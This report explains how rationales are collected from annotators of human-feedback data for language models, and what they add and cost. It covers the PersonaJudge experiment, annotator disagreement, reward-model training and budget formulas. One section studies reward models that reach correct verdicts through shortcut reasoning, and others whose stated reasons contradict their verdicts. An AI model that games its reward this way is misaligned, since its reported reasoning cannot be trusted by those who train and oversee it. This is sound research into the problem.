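# Collecting individual reasons from large numbers of annotators for human-feedback data

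## What is being collected, and why is it hard to get from many people?

Human-feedback data are records of people's judgments about what AI models produce. Developers use these records to train and test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Typically, a company pays or recruits annotators, who read a prompt and two answers and decide which answer is better, or that neither is. Each decision is a preference judgment, and its recorded outcome is a label. Most datasets record little besides the label. A rationale is the annotator's stated reason for the decision.

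Rationales matter most for learning how a particular person judges, as opposed to people in general. They take far more effort than choices, and the effort grows with each person added to the annotator pool, the group supplying judgments for a dataset.

### How judgments become a training signal

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a main reason for collecting comparisons is that most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a formula for one. In the method the book is named after (RLHF), annotators first compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that its numbers predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers get high numbers. Some newer methods train on the pairs directly, without a separate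 reward model, but they rely on the same labels.

The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the annotator, so if 60 out of 100 people choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4 whether all 100 lean slightly towards A or 60 always want A and 40 always want B. This is pooled modelling, which uses the same rewards for everybody. An individual model also takes the person as an input, so it can predict different choices for the 60 and the 40.

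Developers often discard information before they apply the formula. Annotators may rate how strongly they prefer an answer, as on the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, but Lambert notes that training still reduces the rating to a binary choice. When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority verdict.

Increasingly, developers also use a language model as an "LLM judge", which reads general criteria and two answers and picks the better one. They check its choices against human labels. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such judges aim to match the consensus of a pool of annotators, not the judgment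 of any one of them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders per text and found that individual models generally agreed more with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. Some of the difference is statistical, because a vote smooths out one coder's mistakes, but a judge that agrees well with the majority can still be wrong about the people who dissent.

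### The kinds of rationale

*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, sorted human explanations into highlights, free text and structured forms. For preference judgments, the simplest request is a sentence or two of free text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked for 10 to 50 words with each choice. With free text, annotators can write anything, including reasons too vague to use.

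Annotators write less when they highlight passages or tick reasons from a list. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Three pilot annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in 100 answers and gave a short reason for each. The researchers grouped those reasons into a list of 20 for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and four new annotators then marked passages and ticked reasons from the list. These four agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. They may not have held opposed views, because nobody had asked them to mark everything, and an unticked box may stand for a reason the annotator would have accepted if prompted. *LiTEx* (2025) illustrates another weakness of highlighting, which is that two people can highlight the same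 words and explain them differently, or highlight different words and give the same explanation.

The most detailed form of rationale is the retrospective think-aloud, a spoken account that the annotator gives after judging. In He and colleagues' version, annotators first chose between two answers, or marked them as equal, while software logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. They then watched a replay of their session and explained how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each answer and why they made their choice. Speaking afterwards doesn't disturb the judgment, but the account may be partly a rationalisation. The logs, known as interface telemetry, are not rationales because they show where an annotator lingered but not why.

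### One label, two reasons

A sample record in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, a public collection of annotator judgments, shows how much a label can leave out. A user asks a model to change one sign in a line of Python code. The first answer reprints the whole function with the change made, and the second gives only the corrected line. Three annotators gave the same score, rating the first answer better. One wrote that the full code was ready to use, whereas the single line left the user with more work. Another wrote that the answer met the request accurately and that the code ran as expected.

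Suppose the next item pairs a complete program that has a bug with a single correct line. Ana's and Ben's reasons suggest that she will lean towards the program and he will lean towards the line. Their labels have matched perfectly so far, so a model trained only on those labels would have no basis for predicting a disagreement. The reasons provide a basis, though an imperfect one, since Ana may spot the bug and change her mind. The real record can't show whether the prediction holds, because the sample lists scores and reasons without annotator identifiers, so nobody can link Ana's judgment there to her next one.

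The best counts of such cases come from a simpler task called natural language inference, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that annotators gave the same label with very different explanations in about 13% of items. The same person can also give different reasons for the same label. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators judged 170 items twice, once from a text and once from a picture, and in 157 of the 850 pairs of judgments the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. That share is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the researchers picked items where the pattern of disagreement shifted between the two versions. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that a shared type of reasoning predicts a shared label better than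 a shared label predicts shared reasoning. None of these studies used preference judgments. Two long answers presumably leave more room for differing reasons than two sentences do, but that is an extrapolation.

### Disagreement as error and disagreement as information

Whether any of this matters depends on how one interprets disagreement between annotators. An older view, still common in practice, treats it as error around a correct answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present a recent and careful version of this view in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each pair of answers has a hidden true preference. They estimate how often each annotator reports each verdict given each possible true preference, alternating between inferring the true preferences from the votes and using those inferences to update the annotators' estimated rates.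 An annotator's reliability is the average probability of reporting the true preference. Each pair then gets a consistency score of 1 − H, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the reliability-weighted vote. A 5-to-0 vote scores 1, while a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable annotators scores about 0.03 and gets less weight in training.

This works well against carelessness, but an annotator who steadily prefers short answers in a pool that prefers long ones will also tend to be rated unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical device, not a claim that only one answer is right, but the calculation penalises principled and careless dissent alike. Filtering has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed best on each item and dropped the item if even those differed widely, because they took this to mean that the task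 was too subjective or that somebody had missed something.

The rival view holds that disagreement carries information about people. Chua, Lee and colleagues illustrate this in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia, so choosing a single winner discards one of them. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority support. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on roughly 80% of prompts. The written justifications are better evidence, because they show that some of the discarded answers made sense from a coherent local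 or practical standpoint.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides larger and more direct evidence. The researchers obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five each). Annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. The researchers sorted the causes of a sample of disagreements from each dataset into ten categories within four classes. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

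| Class | What the annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
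| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One way of refusing versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and fabrications in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that most disagreements come from individual leanings, not annotator mistakes. Factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Errors in the answers played a part in up to a quarter, so the older view has some basis. The researchers collected no new annotations. They identified the causes from their own reading of each dispute, and when they labelled fresh examples separately, they agreed with one another only moderately.

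Reward models trained on these data hardly distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 80% chance of winning when annotators disagreed and 79% when they agreed. An LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs and 73% of the agreed ones, although on HelpSteer2 it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed. The models date from 2024, but training on majority labels remains common. Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a spread of opinion instead of a single value, and these detected disputed pairs somewhat better than chance. Such a model can estimate how divided a pool of annotators will be, but not who will take which side or why.

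*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels express no preference at all, because people will choose when asked to, even if they have no preference. It argues that other labels differ because annotators interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rationale could reveal these different interpretations, but it is less useful for detecting missing preferences, since a person with no real preference can still produce a reason on request.

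### The open problem

In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that think-aloud accounts helped a model predict individual annotators more than the other records they tried, but took roughly five times as long to collect as the judgments. They left open how to "scale per-evaluator reasoning collection to large annotator pools". This means collecting rationales from many people, in enough detail to show what each person weighed, and linking each person's rationales across many judgments with a name or a stable code.

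Linking explanations to individual annotators matters because a single explanation reveals little about its author. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to tell which of four annotators had produced a label and explanation in a language-inference task. It was right about 57% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Some of that signal comes from writing habits such as sentence length, so the result shows that annotators are consistent, but not that their criteria are. Explanations collected without annotator identifiers cannot be combined this way.

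Existing collections tend to meet only two of three conditions: detailed reasons, links to the individuals who gave them, and a large number of annotators. The collection from He and colleagues has detailed reasons linked to individuals, but only from 32 people. NVIDIA has comments of 50 to 250 words on about 40,000 pairs of answers, but its published sample doesn't link them to individual people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which follows 3,603 individual annotators but has only short explanations, for 44% of their comparisons.

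The conditions are hard to meet together because the total labour is the number of people times the judgments each must explain times the minutes each explanation takes. The supervision required also multiplies. The 32 annotators in He and colleagues' study were professionals on an in-house team, and they still had a guided introduction and ten practice items that the researchers reviewed. Because explaining their choices was mentally taxing, they could stop after every batch of ten.

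## How much do an annotator's reasons add to that person's labels?

On the best available evidence, an annotator's reasons add a little to that person's labels. He and colleagues gave language models examples of a person's past judgments and had the models predict that person's new ones. Adding the person's spoken reasons to the examples raised average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on one task and 3.6 on another. This appears to be the only published experiment that compares predictions of the same people's preference judgments with and without their reasons.

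### The PersonaJudge experiment

He and colleagues took 1,400 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, half for a helpfulness task and half for a harmlessness task. Annotators read a conversation of three to five turns and two possible replies, then chose the more helpful (or more harmless) reply or marked the pair as neutral. Of the 32 annotators, 21 worked on each task, including ten who did both. The annotators each made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200, and each conversation was judged by three people.

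The annotators then explained each judgment aloud while watching the replay. The researchers stored these accounts as text and the telemetry as a list of timed events, including mouse movements with screen coordinates.

They used in-context learning rather than training a model on this data. They put a few of one person's judgments into a prompt and asked an existing model to judge a new item as that person would. For each person and task, they drew the examples from 40 judgments and tested the model on the other 60.

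The model made each prediction in up to two steps. It first predicted whether the person would have a preference. If it predicted one, it was then given a second prompt to predict which reply the person would prefer. The researchers balanced the examples in the first prompt between neutral and non-neutral judgments, and the examples in the second between judgments favoring each reply. They skipped the first step for two annotators who rarely chose neutral on helpfulness.

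The experiment varied three things, each in four ways:

- the content of the examples: labels alone, labels with reasons, labels with telemetry, or all three
- the number of examples: one, two, four or eight
- the model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier

That makes 64 settings and 161,280 predictions. The researchers drew the examples only once for each person and setting, so the random choice of examples adds an unknown amount of noise.

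### What the reasons and the telemetry added

The table gives the average share of judgments that the models predicted correctly. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would score 33.3%.

| What the model saw about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labels and telemetry | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Labels, telemetry and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
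| Labels and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

On a 60-item test, adding an annotator's reasons to their labels gave about one more correct prediction per person on harmlessness and about two more on helpfulness. Only the helpfulness gain is statistically significant (p = 0.002).

The two tasks also differ in how much the labels helped on their own. Labels account for 3.7 of the 5.3 points between the bottom and top rows on harmlessness, but only 0.5 of 4.1 on helpfulness. The neutral option probably explains part of this difference. Annotators chose neutral for 44% of harmlessness items, whereas models with no examples chose it for 1% or 2%. A few labels are enough to show a model that people use the neutral option, and there was less to gain from that on helpfulness, where annotators chose it 31% of the time.

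The headline gains in He et al. are larger, at 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved them with eight examples that included reasons, reaching 58.1% and 55.8%. But the comparison is with the same model given no examples, so the gains include whatever the labels contributed. This setting was also a favourable choice from 64. After the researchers corrected for that number, only three settings showed a significant gain on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, since examples with reasons but no telemetry beat the same model's no-example score in 30 of 32 comparisons.

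Accuracy levelled off after four examples. On harmlessness, it rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight. On helpfulness, it rose from 49.1% with one to 51.9% with four and was the same with eight. A longer history may still contain useful information that prompting doesn't capture. In a language-inference task, Chen and colleagues put 50 of an annotator's labels and explanations into a small model's prompt, and it correctly predicted 54% of that annotator's other labels. When they trained the same model on the annotator's full training set, it predicted 64%. The gap between prompting and training was smaller for larger models, so how many reasons to collect from each person depends partly on how developers will use them.

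Telemetry made predictions worse. Adding it to labels lowered performance by about three points on harmlessness, a significant drop, and about one on helpfulness. It also cancelled most or all of the benefit of reasons when the prompt contained both. He et al. limit this conclusion to the format they used, a raw list of events. They suggest that summaries, such as total reading time or the number of times a person reread a reply, might work better. The result doesn't show that reading behaviour contains no information about preferences, because a list of mouse coordinates is an unusual input for a language model.

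### Is the model learning about the person?

Examples could help merely by showing a model what the task looks like. To test this, He and colleagues compared predictions made from a person's own examples with predictions made from other annotators' examples, keeping the model and the type and number of examples the same. Predictions from the person's own examples scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness (47.7% against 45.0%) and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness (51.5% against 47.1%). Both differences were significant. Using a person's own examples improved predictions for 15 of the 21 harmlessness annotators and 20 of the 21 helpfulness annotators.

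He and colleagues say that this advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more, which they take as a sign of real personalisation. Their figures show this pattern only for harmlessness. On helpfulness, the advantage was 4.0 points with one example and 4.2 with eight. The swap is still good evidence that the models picked up something about individual annotators. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the published averages mix all four kinds of example and the advantage also appears with labels alone.

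Annotators disagreed with the majority verdict of the three people who judged an item in 20% of harmlessness cases and 23% of helpfulness cases. A model that always predicted the majority verdict would get all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got 36.7% and 36.0% of them right. As He and colleagues point out, a method that knows only the group's view could not do this, but choosing at random among three verdicts would get 33.3% right.

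When the model also departed from the majority on these items, it chose the person's actual verdict 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice between the remaining two verdicts. But a model with no information about the person could get the same result if one of those two verdicts was more plausible for most items, so the swapped examples are better evidence.

PersonaJudge failed the most demanding check, which was to beat always guessing each person's most common label, regardless of the replies. That guess is right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. Averaged over all 64 settings, PersonaJudge scored 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant.

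For one harmlessness annotator, the four models matched the person's verdicts between 5% and 18% of the time without examples, and 78% of the time on average with four examples. The most likely explanation is that this person marked most pairs as neutral. If so, always answering "neutral" would have worked about as well.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method for two reasons. First, the 64-setting average includes the settings with telemetry and those with a single example. Examples with reasons averaged 50.5% on harmlessness, level with the guess, and 53.7% on helpfulness, about seven points above it, though He and colleagues did not publish a significance test for that comparison. Second, the balanced prompts did not show how often each person chose neutral, which is the kind of information the guess relies on. A prompt that stated each person's rate of neutral verdicts might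 do better than either the guess or the balanced prompts.

Based on the rates of dissent, another annotator's verdict on the same item would match a given annotator's about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness, excluding items on which all three annotators disagreed. On those same items, PersonaJudge averaged 49.0% and 52.7%, so on helpfulness the models did about as well as one other person would. How much they could still improve depends on how often annotators would give the same verdict if they judged an item again, which He and colleagues did not measure.

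### Who is hard to predict

Averaged over all settings, prediction accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 38% to 57% on harmlessness and from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict on both tasks (correlations with accuracy of −0.46 and −0.68). Those who often chose neutral were much harder to predict on helpfulness (−0.89) but only slightly harder on harmlessness (−0.27).

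The correlation with neutral verdicts is partly an artefact. Even with examples, the models recognised only 36% of neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness, so annotators who gave many were bound to score badly. For the two helpfulness annotators who hardly ever chose neutral, the models had only two verdicts to pick from. The correlation with disagreement is harder to dismiss because it remained after the researchers accounted for neutral verdicts, although on helpfulness it then fell just short of significance.

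Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). Their predictability on the two tasks was only weakly correlated (0.18). Ten people are too few to settle either point, but a developer probably can't assume that annotators who are easy to predict on one task will be easy to predict on another.

Individual modelling is mainly useful for dissenters, whom a pooled model serves worst, but PersonaJudge also predicted these annotators least accurately.

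### Newer models and neighbouring tasks

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. A stronger model might extract more from a person's reasons, or it might infer the same things from the labels, in which case the reasons would add less.

In the closest later work, *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score about 300 product ideas on qualities such as novelty and market size. They gave Qwen3 models of several sizes up to nine past scores, either from the expert whose score they wanted to predict or from other experts. On most qualities, the expert's own scores led to better predictions, and the advantage was greater for larger models. This agrees with the swapped-example result, though they discarded predictions in which the model reported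 less than 80% confidence. They gave the models only scores, so the study didn't test what reasons would add.

Other recent results suggest that predicting individuals remains difficult. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 people who had used a tool that tailors research reports to its user. LLM judges then tried to predict how satisfied these people had been, but none did better than always guessing the most common rating. That guess is hard to beat because users were happy with 73% of what the tool produced. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated answers that models had personalised for them, and the best LLM judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37.

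Two studies of language inference include reasons, but neither isolates how much they add. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report a large gain for a system that predicts four annotators' labels and writes their explanations. Its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed labels and false ones, was 92 to 94, against 70.5 for a system without explanations. The explanations probably did not cause this gain. One of the two designs has no trainable connection from the explanation writer back to the label predictor, and in the other, the researchers froze the label predictor while they trained the explanation writer. The 70.5 also comes from an earlier paper, so other changes to the system may account for the difference.

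In a more informative study, Chen and colleagues trained a model on one annotator's labels and explanations, then trained it further to prefer that annotator's explanation to another annotator's explanation of the same label. The further training made the model's output easier to recognise as the annotator's but barely changed its accuracy at predicting the annotator's labels, which fell from 63.8% to 62.7% with one model and stayed at 51.2% with another. A model can thus get better at explaining things the way a person does without getting better at predicting what the person will decide. The study did not include a model trained on labels alone, so we don't know how much the explanations helped in the first round of training.

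### Reasons as training data for a pooled reward model

Reasons have produced bigger gains in pooled models, which learn one standard for everybody. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that list reasons before giving a verdict. Developers usually reward such a model for a correct verdict whatever its reasons, so it can learn shortcuts.

In one of their cases, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the answer that human experts preferred. The experts had given four reasons, including that the losing answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3 gave three of those reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the winning answer for its emoji and for stating that it was under 100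 characters.

To measure this at scale, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that made HelpSteer3) took the comments that annotators had written for HelpSteer3 and used GPT-5 to split them into separate, concrete points. They kept 1,000 test items with three to seven points each. A language model then compares these points with the reward model's reasons and gives each human point a score from 0 (missed) to 1 (fully covered). Each of the reward model's reasons can count towards only one human point, so one vague reason can't earn credit several times. The resulting measure, called rationale consistency, is

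RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k),

where N is the number of items, n_k is the number of human points for item k, and S_k is the highest total score that any such pairing gives. In the advertising case o3 scores 3/4, or 75%, and o3-mini scores 0. Two quite different language models gave almost identical results when they did the matching. Even the best of 19 recent models averaged only about 40%.

The researchers trained the reward model on the product of two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict makes the product 0 however good the reasons are. The second is average precision, which is higher when the model covers more of the human points and lists the matching reasons near the top. Suppose there are four human points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the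 average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the first and second reasons had matched instead, it would have been 0.5. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

The table compares the two ways of training the larger reward model, which has 30 billion parameters. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model picks the better answer. The Arena Hard scores are for a language model that the researchers trained using the reward model.

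| Test | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Arena Hard, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Arena Hard, difficult prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

The smaller reward model gained even more on JudgeBench, from 70.0% to 79.1%. Only the result in the last row is doubtful, because its margins of error overlap.

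Training on verdicts alone also made the models' reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% with verdict-only training, but rose to 37% when the reward also included reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. So there is good evidence that reasons keep a reward model checking the answers when surface cues would otherwise be enough to reach a verdict.

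### Why a pooled gain does not carry over to individuals

Wang and colleagues achieved this by removing most of what is individual about the reasons. They merged the comments of the three people who judged each item into one list, and told GPT-5 to drop subjective or vague remarks and ignore points on which the comments conflicted. For a separate creative-writing test, they removed every item on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. These steps are sensible for producing a clean shared standard, but they leave a model no way to learn that one annotator cares about tone and another about length.

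Ana and Ben both preferred the full program, Ana because it was ready to use and Ben because it was correct. A merged list of reasons would contain both points if both passed the filter. A reward model trained on that list would learn that completeness and correctness each count in an answer's favour, which is useful. It would not learn which matters more to Ana, so it would still have to predict the same verdict for both people when a complete program with a bug is compared with a single correct line.

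The tests have a similar bias. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is usually right and careful checking helps everybody. On creative writing, which depends more on taste, training with the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 24% to 25%. Taste may be harder to learn from merged lists, or the training data may just have contained a different kind of task.

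In He and colleagues' data, a model that always gave the majority verdict would match individual annotators on 80% of harmlessness items and 77% of helpfulness items, excluding items with no majority. Both figures are far above anything PersonaJudge achieved. But such a model would be wrong whenever an annotator dissented. Better training on shared reasons could raise a model to the same accuracy without teaching it anything about any single annotator.

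## How much time and money does a reason cost?

Annotators in He and colleagues' study took just under a minute to choose between two replies and then about five minutes to explain the choice aloud.

| Time per item | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment, mean (median) | 56.2 s (48.0 s) | 57.4 s (47.0 s) |
| Spoken reasons, mean (median) | 308.5 s (280.6 s) | 275.3 s (209.8 s) |
| Both, mean | 364.7 s | 332.7 s |

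The median gives the time for a typical item, but a budget depends on the mean, because total time is the mean multiplied by the number of items. For helpfulness, the mean is more than a minute above the median, so a minority of very long accounts took up much of the time. Over 100 items, an annotator spent about an hour and a half judging and about eight hours explaining. Across the whole collection, annotators spent about 66 hours judging and 341 hours explaining.

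The five-to-one ratio is approximate because the researchers timed the two stages differently. For judgments, they counted from the start of an item to the final click on a verdict and removed pauses longer than 30 seconds. For reasons, they used the length of the recording, which includes silences but excludes the time before the annotator started speaking.

### Two seconds for a copied excerpt

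A large crowdsourcing experiment seems to contradict these figures. For *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how relevant web pages were to a search on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the standard version of the task, workers only chose a rating. In the rationale version, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third version, workers reviewed somebody else's rating and excerpt. Each version collected five judgments for each of 700 pages, for a total of 10,500 judgments.

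Experienced workers averaged 27 seconds without an excerpt and 29 seconds with one. The researchers had expected a much bigger difference. In a pilot, they paid ten cents for the rationale version and five for the standard one. After seeing the times converge, they paid five cents for both in the main study.

The two-second gap applies only to experienced workers, defined as those who had completed at least 20 tasks. Only 8% of the roughly 415 workers in each version had done so. These 33 or so people produced about half the judgments, and the researchers gave no comparable average for the other half. Even the experienced workers got faster over their first 20 tasks, and they did so more gradually when they had to supply an excerpt. Two seconds is therefore the extra time needed once people have learned the task, not the average over the whole job.

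*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, points out that equal pay may also have distorted the comparison. Workers who expected the rationale version to be slower could have avoided it, abandoned it or rushed. If the slower workers left, those who reached 20 tasks would be unusually fast.

### Twice the time for highlights

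The method began with *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), in which annotators judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. Two of the researchers and two paid students each labelled one set of 50 reviews, highlighted phrases in a second set of 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both on a third set of 50. The table gives their times per kilobyte of text (roughly 1,000 characters).

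| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 s | 24 s | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 7 s | 30 s | 4.5 |
| Researcher 1 | 9 s | 17 s | 1.9 |
| Researcher 2 | 25 s | 61 s | 2.4 |

Zaidan and colleagues report that highlighting reasons while labelling took roughly twice as long as labelling alone for everyone except the second student. That student was the fastest of the four at labelling but neither the fastest nor the slowest when also highlighting, so the student's high ratio comes largely from fast labelling. The added seconds are a safer guide for budgeting than the ratio.

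*LEAN-LIFE* (2020), which presents an annotation tool for text, similarly reports that a label with an explanation took twice as long as a label alone.

### Why the figures differ

These studies measured the cost of different tasks. A worker who has just judged a web page has usually seen a passage that supports the rating, so copying it takes little extra thought. He et al. asked for an explanation of the whole decision.

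An excerpt is cheap partly because it shows only where some of the evidence is, not how the annotator weighed it. Excerpts also work badly when the reason is that something is missing. Kutlu and colleagues note that no single passage can prove that a whole page is irrelevant, and some workers entered "N/A". In about 10% of cases, workers typed a stock phrase saying that the text had not helped. Preference judgments would often have the same problem, since an annotator may reject an answer for leaving something out.

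Zaidan and colleagues' annotators were all faster when they labelled and highlighted together than when they did the two jobs separately. The first student took 24 seconds per kilobyte to do both together and a total of 39 seconds to do them separately, because reading the review once served both purposes. The replays used by He and colleagues required a second pass through each item, but left the original judgment undisturbed.

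Instructions can change the time and money needed as much as the format does. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and their timings imply about one to four minutes per review. *ERASER* (2019), a set of tests for models that explain their decisions, asked annotators to mark every relevant passage. They averaged 5 minutes on a film review, 21 minutes on a document of 800 to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and 31 minutes on a medical document.

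Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the five minutes. The annotators in the study by He and colleagues each explained at least 100 judgments, so they would easily have counted as experienced on Mechanical Turk. The researchers did not report whether explanations got shorter as the work went on.

### A cost formula

The cost of a collection can be written as

C = w × [N × (t_L + s × t_R) + P × h] + s × N × k.

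Here w is the hourly wage, N is the number of judgments, t_L and t_R are the hours needed for a label and a reason, and s is the share of judgments that annotators explain. P is the number of annotators, h is the hours of training each one needs, and k is the cost of transcribing and auditing one reason.

Suppose a developer wanted a spoken reason for each of the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the vendor that supplied the dataset's annotators set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education level. If each reason took 292 seconds, the average across He and colleagues' two tasks, the reasons alone would take about 18,900 hours and cost $0.5 million to $1.7 million. The labels would take about 3,700 hours and cost $0.1 million to $0.33 million.

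This is an illustration, not an estimate of what that project would have paid, because it applies the speed of 32 in-house professionals to a different task and to annotators in five countries. The next table shows how much the result depends on the kind of reason, using the same number of comparisons and the same wages. Its middle row assumes that an explanation doubles a labelling time of 57 seconds.

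| How annotators explain | Added time each | Added hours | Added pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an excerpt, once experienced | 2 s | 130 | $3,600–$11,700 |
| Highlighting or writing | 57 s | 3,700 | $0.1–0.33 million |
| Narrating a replay | 292 s | 18,900 | $0.5–1.7 million |

Training annotators could add as much time as the labels do. Ten practice items, as in He and colleagues' study, would take each annotator nearly an hour at the normal pace. For the dataset's 3,603 annotators, that comes to about 3,500 hours, not counting the introduction or the time staff spend reviewing the practice answers. A developer could save most of this time by giving more work to fewer annotators, but would then learn about fewer people.

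Auditing a sample of the recordings is cheaper than auditing all of them. Listening to one in 20 would take about 950 hours. Automatic transcription probably costs little by comparison, but having a person correct every transcript would at least double the hours spent on reasons, because that person would have to listen to each recording in full.

The times in any such budget need to come from a pilot, because when the fee per item is fixed, an underestimate lowers annotators' hourly pay. The *ERASER* researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 per document for the task that turned out to take 21 minutes, or about $4.30 an hour, which the researchers say they had not intended.

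### What else the money could buy

In He and colleagues' study, one judgment with a reason took about as long as six labels without reasons. In the same 407 hours, their annotators could have given nearly 26,000 labels instead of 4,200 labels with reasons. By leaving out reasons, the developer could collect about six times as many labels from each person or, ignoring training, recruit about six times as many people.

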